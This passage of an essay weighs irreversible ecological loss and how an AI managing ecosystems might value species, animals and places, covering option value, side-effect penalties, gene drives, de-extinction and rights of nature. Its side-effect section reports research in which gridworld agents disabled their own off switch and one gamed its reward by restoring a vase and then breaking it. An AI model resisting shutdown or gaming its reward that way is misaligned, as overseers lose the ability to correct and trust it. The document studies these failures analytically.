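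Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a wild perennial relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The option value was still $328 million. A planner who expected to learn more should therefore have developed the habitat only if the immediate gain exceeded $328 million, while one who ignored learning would have developed it for any immediate gain.

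The result depends on how good the information is. Suppose the owners' test for the drug is right only four times in five. The test comes back positive with probability 0.35. The wetland is then worth 40 × 0.2 / 0.35, or about 22.9, so they keep it. If the test comes back negative, they drain it. Waiting is now worth 4 + 0.35 × 22.9 + 0.65 × 10 = 18.5, and draining at once is better. A steward that recommends waiting should therefore have a research plan and an estimate of how accurate the research will be.

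Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the owners learn does not depend on whether they develop. This is reasonable for the frog, because chemists can study it without draining the wetland. It is much less reasonable for a burnt heath, because nobody can find out how the plants respond to fire without burning some of them. The owners would learn more from a small trial on part of the heath than from waiting.

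Their proof covers all-or-nothing choices. When a planner can choose partial development, the rule that learning favours caution sometimes fails. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The formula also needs numbers like the 40 and the 0.25, and for most species nobody can list the possible discoveries, let alone their probabilities.

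### Protecting without the probabilities

The safe minimum standard avoids the need for those numbers. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it in 1952, and Richard Bishop restated it in 1978 for endangered species. It requires keeping enough of a species and its habitat for the species to survive, unless the cost to society is unacceptably large. In the wetland example, permanent protection can cost at most 16, because draining yields 20 and a protected wetland that proves worthless yields 4. The owners can decide whether 16 is too much without knowing anything about the frogs. For a steward, the standard would be a constraint that every plan must keep the species alive unless doing so costs more than some ceiling.

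Economists object, correctly, that the standard gives no way to set the cost ceiling and that whoever sets it puts a price on the species. But the owners then have to name that price in advance and defend it, and anyone who wants to let the species go extinct has to justify doing so. In Alberta, a published ceiling would have forced the province to say whether industry's forgone income counted as part of the cost of protecting caribou habitat.

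The ceiling also applies to each species separately. If each of 1,000 species costs $1 million to protect and the ceiling is $2 million, the steward must protect them all, for $1 billion. An agency with only $500 million would again have to rank them.

The precautionary principle is about evidence more than cost. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an action until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these versions forbid everything, because acting and not acting usually both carry risks. For example, poisoning the rats on an island may kill seabirds, but the rats may also kill seabirds if they are left alone.

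Telling a steward to "assume the worst" doesn't settle the matter either, because cautious rules can disagree. In the wetland example, the worst result of keeping the wetland permanently is 4 and the worst result of draining it is 20, so a steward that chooses the option with the best worst case drains it. A steward that minimises its largest possible regret keeps it, because draining a wetland that proves valuable forfeits 24, while keeping a worthless one forfeits only 16. The Rio wording avoids this problem because it requires less. A steward that followed it could not treat a threat as zero merely because the evidence was weak, but would still have to compare the threats on each side.

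### Penalties for side effects

AI researchers came to irreversible loss by another route. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, just as the owners of a marsh may forget to mention its frogs. One remedy is a general penalty for disrupting the surroundings, which doesn't require the designer to list everything that could break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

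task reward − β × d

where d measures how far the present state has departed from a baseline state, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Their measure of departure, relative reachability, compares what the agent can still bring about from each of the two states. Write R(x, s) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Then

d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline, s) − R(present, s), 0)

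Suppose a wetland has three possible states: flooded with its frogs, flooded without them, and dry. The frogs live nowhere else. While they are alive, all three states can be reached. Draining the wetland kills the frogs, and refilling it does not bring them back, so one of the three states is lost and d is 1/3. If the water is only lowered for a week and the frogs survive, d is 0, provided it does not include the time needed to restore the water level.

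A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. After causing one extinction, a steward with that penalty would have no further reason to avoid causing others.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, it estimates Q, the most reward the agent could go on to earn after a given action. The penalty is

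the sum, over the extra rewards i, of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

and the method scales this before subtracting it from the task reward. The idea is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one once its designers have corrected their mistake. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, with the designers' later correction in place of the news about the wetland.

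Both teams tested their penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Turner and colleagues used five, including tests of whether an agent would push a crate into a corner or disable an off switch. Their full method got the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and an agent with no penalty in two. In the crate test, their method worked with as few as five random reward functions.

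Neither measure transfers easily from these early tests to a forest. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, and a landscape with 100 species, each present or absent, has more than 10³⁰ states. Later work has kept the basic structure but changed its components. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra rewards with scores from several overseers, adjusts the strength of the penalty as mistakes occur, and tests the result on coding tasks and text games. Another approach, mentioned in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), learns which changes are reversible from the order in which events occur. If A often precedes B and B never precedes A, the change from A to B is probably irreversible. Ecologists have long records of ponds filling and drying, but each species goes extinct only once, so the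 method would have the least data on the most serious losses.

### Which baseline suits a changing ecosystem

A side-effect penalty needs a baseline, and in nature the baseline moves. Krakovna and colleagues compared three.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the present with | What went wrong in a gridworld | A parallel in an ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner could not eat it | Putting out every natural fire |
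| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase, collected its reward, then put the vase back to break | Moving stranded fish to safety for a reward, then returning them |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Nothing in these tests | Harm that idleness would also have caused goes unpenalised |

The starting state is a particularly poor baseline for a steward. Rivers shift and ponds silt up, and an agent with this penalty would try to keep everything as it was at the start.

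The stepwise inaction baseline did best, but Krakovna and colleagues point out a flaw. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Many reserves also need continual management to avoid harm. If a steward takes over a reserve where rangers have controlled foxes for decades, doing nothing means that the foxes return and eat the ground-nesting birds. A steward that flooded the nests would therefore receive little or no penalty.

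A better baseline would be continuing the present management, just as the driver's baseline would be following the road. Krakovna and colleagues say such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general, but a single reserve usually has a management plan. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, which compares an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. For a reserve, this would mean predicting what the rangers would have done, including their mistakes.

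### When doing nothing is irreversible

Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise inaction baseline partly because it never penalizes doing nothing. Overman and Bayati also treat the baseline action as the safe fallback, and say that it may simply be "do nothing". *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training language models from a written specification, quotes a similar instruction to prefer caution because "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot". But when a species is in decline, missing an opportunity to intervene can itself be a catastrophic error. Australia lost the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, after researchers had documented its decline for years. The government approved a captive-breeding rescue in 2009, but the rescuers found only one bat and failed to catch it. They recorded its last call that August.

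Waiting keeps an option open only if the option survives the wait. In the wetland example, let s be the chance that the frogs live through the first period. If they die, the owners drain the land in the second. Waiting is then worth

4 + 0.25s × 40 + (1 − 0.25s) × 10 = 14 + 7.5s

When s is 0.5, waiting is worth 17.75, so draining at once is better. But if the owners can keep the frogs alive at a cost of 1, waiting is worth 20.5 and is again the better choice. The intervention preserves the option to decide later, but a steward that treated intervention as risky and inaction as safe would reject it.

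Only one of the two side-effect measures penalises a rescue. Suppose a disease will kill the frogs unless the steward treats them. Without treatment, only two of the wetland's three states will remain reachable; with it, all three will. Relative reachability penalises only decreases, so the rescue incurs no penalty. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction. If the steward applied that rule to the three states, saving the frogs would incur a penalty of 1/3, the same as draining a healthy wetland. Neither measure penalises letting the frogs die, so the objective itself must include their survival.

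Both teams found a problem with the version that penalises only decreases. In their tests, agents with this version disabled their own off switch, because staying on increased what they could do. Agents penalised for any change mostly left the switch alone, but Krakovna and colleagues accept that this penalty also makes it harder for an agent to do good. A steward's builders could instead penalise only decreases in what the ecosystem can become, and protect the off switch with a separate constraint. Nobody appears to have tested that combination on a realistic ecosystem.

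### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population by breaking the ordinary rules of inheritance. A parent with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half of its offspring, but GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) explains that a drive can raise this to more than 90%. If q is the drive's share of the gene copies in a population, parents with one copy pass it on 90% of the time, mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm, its share in the next generation is

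q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.9

Starting from 1%, the drive reaches about 65% after eight generations and 94% after ten. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay near 1%.

allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that Tanzanian researchers are developing gene drives that stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria. Conservationists are interested in using gene drives against invasive animals. New Zealand wants to eradicate the brushtail possum, which eats the eggs and chicks of the country's birds. But the possum is native to Australia, and if a few possums carrying the drive crossed the sea, they could spread it there too.

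Quasi-option value gives a good reason to delay a release while caged trials continue. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need such evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. But during the delay people die of malaria, and an invasive predator on an island may drive a native bird to extinction. Releasing and waiting then both involve irreversible loss, and the steward has to compare how many future options each rules out and how much it would learn by waiting.

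Whether a release is irreversible depends partly on how the steward describes the world. A second gene drive might overwrite the first and restore the mosquitoes' old behaviour while leaving altered DNA behind. The release would then count as reversible if the steward's records contain only whether mosquitoes carry malaria, but not if they contain genomes.

### De-extinction

The claim that a company can reverse extinction has the same ambiguity. Colossal Biosciences, a firm in Dallas, presented three "dire wolf" pups in April 2025 and announced two more on 1 December 2026. Lapointe (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences Unveils 2 New Dire Wolf Pups*, reports that all five are grey wolves with 20 edits across 14 genes, which give them the size, white coat and strong shoulders of the extinct animal. In *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"* (2026), the biologist Jerry Coyne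 puts the difference between the two species at 12 million DNA bases. If each edit changed one base, the company has changed one in every 600,000 of the bases that differ.

Nield (2026), *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*, covers an argument that Andrew Davinack and Charlotte Daniels made in *Biology Letters* in 2026. They hold that a species is a continuous line of populations with a history, so extinction ends something that a rebuilt genome cannot restart, however many edits it contains. They think cloning from preserved cells has a stronger claim to be de-extinction, as with the Pyrenean ibex cloned in 2003, though the animal did not survive. They also distinguish between aims that are all called "de-extinction", such as restoring a lineage, recreating its traits, or finding a substitute to fill its place in an ecosystem. Colossal responds to the worry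 about small numbers by saying that the newest pups come from a new donor cell line, and that a future population will draw its diversity from many such donors. This addresses inbreeding but not the break in the lineage.

A substitute may still be useful. If a lost grazer kept a grassland open, an edited relative that grazes the same way could restore the grassland. This could add value under an objective that measures ecosystem functions, but should add almost none under one that measures Weitzman's distinctiveness, since an edited grey wolf, for example, is very closely related to an ordinary one.

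Sayre's worry that faith in revival will cost species their habitat applies to the wetland too. Suppose its owners believe they can bring the frogs back after draining, at a price of R. Draining now appears to be worth

10 + 0.25 × (40 − R) + 0.75 × 10 = 27.5 − 0.25R

which beats waiting whenever R is below 24. If the product is a common frog with edited markings, it will not make the drug, and the owners will have drained the wetland for the sake of an option they never had. A steward should therefore treat a loss as irreversible until someone has restored the particular thing that the objective counts, in the wild and at a known cost.

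### IUCN's decision on synthetic biology

In October 2025, the members of IUCN, the global union of governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, voted on the use of synthetic biology in conservation. *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (IUCN, 2025), or Motion 133, called the engineering of wild species "irreversible" and invoked the precautionary principle. It failed by one vote, according to GMWatch's critical account, *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). The members instead adopted IUCN's first policy on synthetic biology, with 88% in favour according to Revive & Restore (2025), a group that supports the technology.

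IUCN's policy on synthetic biology, still its latest decision on the subject, neither supports nor opposes the technology. IUCN (2025) describes the policy as setting up case-by-case decisions under a precautionary approach. It lists unintended ecological cascades among the risks, and the recovery of lost genetic diversity and the local eradication of invasive species among the benefits. Supporters and opponents could therefore both appeal to irreversible loss, since it could result from withholding an engineered organism or from releasing one. Case-by-case review gives the builders of an AI steward no general threshold, so for each proposal they would have to record what the release could make permanent, what would disappear during a delay, and what anyone expects to learn before the next decision.

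## Which beings and things have value: people, animals, species or ecosystems

In the wetland example, the frogs were valuable because their skin might contain a useful drug. Many people would say the frogs matter even if chemists find nothing, but would disagree about why. Some care whether individual frogs suffer, others whether the species survives or the wetland keeps functioning. A steward needs to know which of these to count, because a plan can be good for a species but terrible for thousands of animals. Animal Ethics, in *Why current language models should align*, argues that whoever decides which beings matter to an AI system also decides which harms it will overlook.

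### People and sentient animals

The simplest answer is that only people count, and everything else matters only as far as it matters to them. The legal scholar William Baxter took this view in *People or Penguins* (1974). He wrote that the harm the pesticide DDT did to penguins was no reason to stop using it unless people would lose something too. He defended the view largely on practical grounds, arguing that only people take part in collective decisions and that nobody has explained how many votes a penguin should get or who should cast them. He also expected his rule to protect many animals and plants, since people depend on them. In Weitzman's formula, people's fondness for penguins would be included in U.

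The philosopher Richard Routley published the best-known objection in 1973. He imagined the last man on Earth, who spends his final days destroying every animal and plant he can reach. He leaves no other person worse off, so an objective that counts only human welfare gives him no reason to stop, yet most people think he is doing something wrong. A defender of Baxter can answer that we are judging the man's character rather than the outcome. That doesn't help a steward's builders much, because they have to rank outcomes, and on Baxter's view, once no people are left, a dead planet is no worse than a living one.

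Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) extends moral concern to every being that can suffer, which includes mice but not stones. Singer sees no reason to discount a mouse's pain because of its species. He compares actions by their total effects on everyone involved. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan rejects this approach and argues that animals with desires, memories and a sense of their own future have a value that nobody may trade away for a greater benefit to others. Developers of an AI that manages ecosystems would put Singer's view into its objective and Regan's into a constraint on how it pursues that objective.

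Neither view gives weight to rarity. A plant can't suffer, so the last orchid of its kind matters only if some animal or person would be worse off without it, and the last two rhinos of a species count the same as any other two. In 1984 the philosopher Mark Sagoff pointed out that most wild animals die young, many from hunger or predators, so anyone who wants to reduce animal suffering seems obliged to intervene in nature on a vast scale. Regan can reply that a wolf that kills a deer is not a moral agent and violates nobody's rights, so rangers have no duty to stop it. A steward that adds up suffering can't use that reply, because the deer suffers just as much whether or not anyone is to blame.

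### Species and ecosystems

Holmes Rolston argued in his 1985 article "Duties to Endangered Species" that a species is a form of life that maintains itself over thousands of generations, while each individual carries the form for only one lifetime. He called extinction "superkilling" because it ends the form as well as its last members. On San Clemente Island, off California, feral goats were eating three endangered kinds of plant, and the US Navy, which ran the island, planned to shoot thousands of the goats. Animal welfare campaigners objected, but Rolston accepted that his argument justified killing the goats to save the plant species.

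The main objection to Rolston's argument is that a species has no point of view. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that individual elephants can have interests but the species cannot, because a collection has no wants or beliefs. In his view, people may have a duty to preserve a species, but they do not owe it to the species. Rolston's argument also seems to apply to species that most people are willing to eradicate. The Guinea worm, a parasite that grows inside people, has maintained its form for a very long time too, and few people object to the campaign to wipe it out. An AI steward that valued species would need a list of exceptions, or would have to give human welfare enough weight to override the value of the worm.

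In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the forester and wildlife manager Aldo Leopold argued that people first recognised duties within small groups and gradually widened them, and that the next step was to include soils, waters, plants and animals. He valued this community as a whole, writing that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". In 1980 the philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued that, by this standard, an animal's value depends on its effect on the rest of the community, and shooting deer can be a duty where they are too numerous for the land.

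Regan called this kind of view "environmental fascism", since people are also numerous and hard on the land. Callicott later revised his position, saying that membership of the land community adds duties to the ones we already have to our families and fellow citizens, and that the older duties normally come first. This protects people, but a steward's builders would still have to decide when a forest's claim outweighs a human one. They would also have to choose a baseline for "stability", as they would for a side-effect penalty.

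### Instrumental, intrinsic and relational value

Once builders have decided what to count, they still have to decide how it is valuable. IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, uses three categories of value in its *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (2022), usually called the Values Assessment. *Framing conservation* (Elliott, 2020) defines each in plain terms. Something has instrumental value when it serves some other interest, as a mangrove does when it shelters a town from storms. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, whether or not anyone benefits. Relational value comes from the relationship between people and nature, for example when a river is part of a family's identity.

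The difference is clearest in what a steward may substitute. If a sea wall shelters the town equally well, the mangrove loses its instrumental value for that purpose. But a cleaner river in another valley would not replace the family's own.

Researchers have studied these kinds of value unevenly. According to IPBES, 74% of the valuation studies it reviewed focused on instrumental values, 20% on intrinsic values and 6% on relational ones. Among studies from 2010 to 2020, 65% concentrated on improving the condition of nature, 31% on people's quality of life and 4% on social justice. IPBES also found that fewer than 5% of published valuation studies reported any uptake in policy decisions. The figures on focus reflect what researchers chose to study, which may be quite different from what people care about. An AI steward that learned values from this literature would have much more information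 about instrumental values, such as the price of clean water, than about relational ones, such as a family's reasons for refusing to leave its river.

In *"Nature's contributions to people" and peoples' moral obligations to nature*, Piccolo, Taylor and colleagues (2022) criticize the panel's approach from an ecocentric position, which holds that non-human organisms and ecosystems have intrinsic value. They published two months before governments approved the Values Assessment, so they are responding to the panel's earlier work. They argue that the panel's phrase "nature's contributions to people" suggests that nature exists to serve us, and that what the panel calls relational values are mostly instrumental values without a price. On their reading, the panel values a relationship with a forest because it helps people live a good life, which implies that nature has no value where there are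 no people.

Piccolo and colleagues use woodpeckers as an example. Most woodpecker species need large old trees and standing dead ones. If people's idea of a good life involves open country or as much timber as possible, their relationship with the land can drive woodpeckers to extinction, and relational value provides no reason to object. Piccolo and colleagues say this happens even where people are fond of their forests, as in Sweden, which has a notoriously poor record on woodpeckers.

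I think the example shows that relational value is not enough by itself, but not that relational value is instrumental. Someone who loves a forest doesn't value it as a tool, just as people don't value their friends as tools. The Values Assessment also partly answers the complaint by treating intrinsic value as a category of its own, and its review found more than three times as many studies of intrinsic value as of relational value. But a steward can acknowledge the woodpecker's intrinsic value and still cut down the trees unless the builders give the bird's survival a weight or make it a constraint.

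Builders who choose the term "biodiversity" or "ecosystem services" take a position on what has value, perhaps without noticing. Elliott argues that "biodiversity" suits people who believe in intrinsic value, because it refers to living things and their variety and leaves out their ties to people. The Convention on Biological Diversity affirms the intrinsic value of that variety in the first line of its preamble. The Lake Malawi planner is instead rewarded for ecosystem services, which are the benefits people get from nature.

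### Rats, cats and seabirds

On islands with introduced predators, managers have to choose between these views. Ships brought rats, mice and cats to many islands where seabirds nest on the ground or in burrows and have no defence against mammals. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, house mice eat albatross chicks alive. Managers usually kill rodents by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters. The poison prevents blood from clotting, and the animals die of internal bleeding, typically several days after eating it. Managers trap, shoot or poison cats. They have to kill every rodent or cat, because a few survivors can rebuild the population.

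Suppose an island has 10,000 rats and the last 1,000 pairs of a species of petrel, which the rats will eventually wipe out.

| What counts | Poison the rats? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | Perhaps | The cost, and how much people care about the petrel |
| Animal welfare (Singer) | Unclear | How much rats and chicks suffer, and over how many years |
| Animal rights (Regan) | Probably not | Whether anyone may kill rats for the sake of other animals |
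| Species (Rolston) | Yes | Whether the petrel would otherwise die out |
| Ecosystems (Leopold) | Usually | Whether the rats are damaging the island as a whole |

Whether poisoning the rats improves animal welfare overall depends on whether the steward counts animals that will never be born. Suppose each poisoned rat suffers 3 units, each chick killed by rats also suffers 3, and the rats kill 500 chicks a year. Poisoning 10,000 rats causes 30,000 units of suffering and prevents 1,500 a year, so it takes 20 years to prevent as much suffering as it caused. But rats also die without poison. If 10,000 a year would have died of hunger or cold, suffering 1 unit each, poisoning prevents another 10,000 units a year and offsets the suffering it caused in less than three years. It also prevents any enjoyment those future rats would have had. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities.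 The calculation includes the suffering of individual petrels but gives no additional weight to the extinction of their species.

Eradicating introduced mammals from islands has had very good measured results for native wildlife. In 2016, Holly Jones, Nick Holmes and colleagues reviewed 251 eradications on 181 islands. They found that 236 native animal species had benefited and seven had suffered, and that four threatened species had moved to a lower category of extinction risk as a direct result. In a 2022 review, Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from 998 islands, and 88% of the attempts succeeded. On Ascension Island, managers removed the feral cats but accidentally killed 38% of the residents' pet cats as well. In 2012, several years later, a frigatebird found nowhere else returned to nest on the main island.

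Whole ecosystems can also benefit when islands have no rats. Nicholas Graham and colleagues reported in 2018 that rat-free islands in the Chagos Archipelago had 760 times the seabird density of islands with rats. Nutrients from the birds' droppings wash onto the reefs, where fish biomass was 48% greater than around islands with rats. Other differences between the islands may explain part of these gaps.

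Killing can also fail or backfire. Some mice survived the baiting of Gough Island in 2021, so the others died for no lasting gain. On Macquarie Island, rabbits multiplied after managers removed the cats that ate them, and the rabbits stripped the slopes of vegetation. Researchers disagree about how much the loss of the cats contributed. A second campaign removed the rabbits, rats and mice together. Reviews of successful projects can also be too favourable if researchers look mainly for the benefits they expect.

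Supporters of compassionate conservation object to the killing even when it works. In 2018, Arian Wallach, Marc Bekoff and colleagues set out four principles: first do no harm, individuals matter, include all wildlife whatever its origin, and aim for peaceful coexistence. Supporters argue that a rat born on an island did not choose to be there, and that its pain is the same as a native animal's. They also distrust the vocabulary of conservation. Elliott cites similar work suggesting that words like "invasive" and "alien" may subtly encourage people to think of armies or immigrants. Instead of killing, supporters prefer methods such as guard dogs, which have protected little penguins from foxes on Middle Island in Australia.

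Critics, including Matt Hayward and colleagues in 2019, reply that refusing to kill a predator also harms individual animals. The chicks die instead, often painfully, and the deaths continue every year. A few dogs can guard a small penguin colony but not thousands of burrows on a remote mountainside. No harmless method can yet remove every rat from a large island.

This reply works against anyone who wants the least total harm and has good reason to think that the rats cause more of it than the poison, but not against someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die, as Regan's view implies. The two sides can accept the same figures about petrels and still disagree. Giving a steward a rule to "do no harm" would hide this disagreement without settling it, because its builders would still have to decide whether harm includes the deaths of chicks it could have saved.

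I think preventing the loss of a whole species justifies poisoning the rats when the evidence of danger is strong and the chance of success is high. This is a moral judgement that the bird counts cannot prove, and they also don't support killing rats for a small gain in a common bird. Whatever a steward's owners decide, they should have it report how many animals each plan would kill and how, since a plan that mentions only the petrels leaves out the harm to the animals killed. They could also pay for research into less painful methods. A gene drive that made rats infertile would avoid the poisoning, which should weaken the compassionate objection, but it would bring back the risk of an irreversible spread.

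### Giving AI aims beyond human welfare

Studies cited by Pérez-Ortiz (2026) in *Position* found that only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life, sustainability or ecosystems. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems must weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals and the welfare of ecosystems. Several proposals try to specify what such systems should aim for.

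The most modest proposal concerns animals. *AI Alignment*, a paper by Singer, Soenke Ziesche and two co-authors, argues that AI systems should have at least a basic concern for animal welfare, because we should prevent harm to animals when we can do so without giving up much. A steward with this aim would choose the less painful of two equally effective poisons. The aim would not determine whether to poison the rats at all, because sparing them would mean losing a species.

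Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* goes much further, extending coherent extrapolated volition to all sentient beings. Coherent extrapolated volition is an older proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. With Moret's extension, the AI's objective would also include the idealised wishes of rats and petrels. But it is hard to say what a rat would want if it understood island ecology, or whether an animal with that understanding would still be much like a rat.

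Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* describes how much any such objective leaves undecided. It quotes the research group Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much different animals can suffer or enjoy life, on a scale where a human is 1. The median is 0.515 for a pig and 0.031 for a shrimp, which makes one pig equal to about 17 shrimps. But the 90% ranges run from 0.005 to 1.031 for the pig and from 0 to 1.149 for the shrimp, so a shrimp could count for nothing or for more than 200 pigs.

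Anima International also lists how far to intervene in nature, for instance by using gene drives to end predation, among the questions that divide or baffle animal ethicists. It suggests, among other things, training AI on cases that its supporters agree about, such as buying eggs from better farms, but concedes that nobody knows whether the system would then handle hard cases well. This uncertainty matters for ecosystem management, which consists largely of hard cases.

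In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024, revised September 2025) thinks that concern for sentient beings is still too narrow. He defines the biosphere as all life on Earth, understood as interdependent, and proposes one minimal rule, that AI should not harm it. His main argument is that AI should not harm humans, and that harming the biosphere harms humans, much as damage to a body eventually damages its organs. People who care only about human welfare should therefore accept the rule too.

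The argument works for large harms, such as the collapse of the cycles that supply water and oxygen. It is weaker for small ones, because the loss of one petrel species on an uninhabited island may never hurt anybody. If "harm" includes such losses, the second premise is doubtful, and if it excludes them, the rule allows the petrel to die out. Korecki says that death is part of nature's cycles and does not in itself harm the biosphere. He defines harm as breaking those cycles, or more formally as a significant reduction in the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming", or more simply as a fall in the number of living things it can support. The formal definition resembles the side-effect penalty based on reachable states, and it would count the petrel's extinction if the loss was significant enough. The simplest definition might not, since an island could support more living things with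 rats than without them.

Korecki argues that a rule against harming the biosphere could also stop an AI from killing people to protect it, because humans are part of the biosphere. But he also says that a death does not necessarily harm the whole, so the rule protects humanity at best, and a steward would need a separate constraint to protect each person. He thinks it is misguided to try to optimise the biosphere while we understand it so poorly, because helping one species can hurt another. He would rather use AI to study nature, and hopes that it will eventually let people ask animals what they want. A steward that followed this advice would do little damage, but it would have no instruction to rescue a declining species.

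Other proposals concern the planet as a whole. *Environmental alignment for artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for AI behaviour that is consistent with the health of the biosphere, "including but beyond humans". It aims to name the problem and leaves open which goals to choose, how to build them in and how to correct mistakes. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (2025) would guide AI towards "planetary stability", a goal that could rule out a dangerous climate but would hardly be affected by what happens on one island. Pérez-Ortiz would treat the integrity, resilience and limits of ecosystems as design constraints. This avoids having to price them, but someone still has to decide how much damage violates a constraint. She counts conservation among the "wicked" problems, in which people dispute the goal itself and no plan is clearly best.

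*Beyond Human Values*, by Morris and Peng, proposes "reinforcement learning from Earth feedback". This would supplement people's preferences with sources such as climate models, databases of products' environmental impacts, live sensors, and Indigenous knowledge shared with consent. The system would show people the trade-offs instead of a single best answer. Morris and Peng accept that combining carbon levels, extinction rates and water shortages into one signal requires value judgements. After a sensor measures the oxygen in a lake, for example, people still have to decide whether the lake should have more. One commenter on the proposal asked whether the Earth wants to stay the same or to change.

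### Hózhó and relational value

A relational approach starts from the connections among people, other living things and places. Ray and Ray (2026), in *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance*, draw on Hózhó, a Navajo idea of harmony, balance and beauty, and Kaitiakitanga, the Māori idea of guardianship. *Incorporating Indigenous Knowledge Systems into AI Governance* (2024), an earlier version of the study, recommends that developers ask how a system will affect community life, cultural practices and the health of the land, and that communities take part throughout. For an AI steward, whether an outcome is good would depend partly on the state of these relationships.

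The guidance is very general, with no explanation of how to recognise balance or what to do when people disagree about it. If builders turned Hózhó into a score, they would create another proxy that a program could exploit.

Some Indigenous critics object to frameworks that build Indigenous values into AI. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) reports that Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Māori data rights, considers it a form of digital colonialism for outsiders to write such frameworks. He says that treating Hózhó and Kaitiakitanga as equivalent units loses what is particular to each. Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo activist who works to protect water, doubts that anyone can translate this knowledge into AI at all. She points out that even among the Navajo, people in deserts and people in river valleys each have their own local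 knowledge. The researchers concede that their mechanisms remain theoretical until the communities have tested, criticised or refined them.

Taiuru still wants Indigenous people to take part in AI, provided they have real control over how it is designed and used. *Hayoołkááł (a New Dawn)* (Jontry, 2024) describes how students at Diné College, a Navajo institution, think about AI through their own philosophy. One student applied the protective idea of corn pollen to the use of AI in an engineering project. These students were interpreting their own tradition. Developers can't build a relational value into an AI steward from a published definition, because the people in the relationship have to say what would damage it.

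### Who speaks for a river?

Baxter's question about who should cast the penguins' votes has had some practical answers. New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017 made the Whanganui River a legal person, from the mountains to the sea. Two people, together called Te Pou Tupua, act on its behalf. The government nominates one, and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. The law also recognises the saying "I am the river and the river is me", so the river's status rests on people's relationship with it as well as on its intrinsic value.

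The guardians can speak for the river in planning and in court, but they have no veto. Whanganui Port received consent for dredging in 2025. Morris and Peng say the river's status changed the process, because planners had to deal explicitly with its legal standing. They do not show that the status changed how much the port could dredge.

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature rights to exist and to be restored, and allows anyone to go to court on its behalf. Morris and Peng count at least twelve cases between 2008 and 2016 that invoked these rights, and courts upheld the rights in nine of them. In 2021 the Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature to stop mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest with many rare species.

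In 2022 the court had to choose between individuals and ecosystems in the case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey that had lived in a family's home for 18 years and died soon after officials moved her to a zoo. It ruled that individual wild animals have rights too, but these depend on the species and on ecological processes, so a predator does not violate the rights of its prey. The ruling has not ended lethal control; in 2023 conservationists spread poison on Floreana, in Ecuador's Galápagos Islands, to remove introduced rats and cats.

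Korecki suggests that a language model could act as a spokesperson for animals and ecosystems, with access to the relevant laws and to data on their condition. He says that human representatives have their own interests and that nobody can be sure they represent nature well. A model has the same problem, because it learns from human writing and from a company's training. It would also need to know what is good for a river, which it could not learn from water samples alone. The guardians of the Whanganui River have a mandate from the tribes and the government, and people can hold them to account for what they say.

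Letting the AI that manages an ecosystem also represent its interests would be especially unwise. In 2017 an Indian court declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and appointed government officials as their guardians. According to Morris and Peng, these officials belonged to the same administration that had failed for decades to control the rivers' pollution. India's Supreme Court suspended the order four months later, citing concerns that included liability and whether the scheme could work.

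## Conservation that displaced local peoples, and rights as limits on an objective

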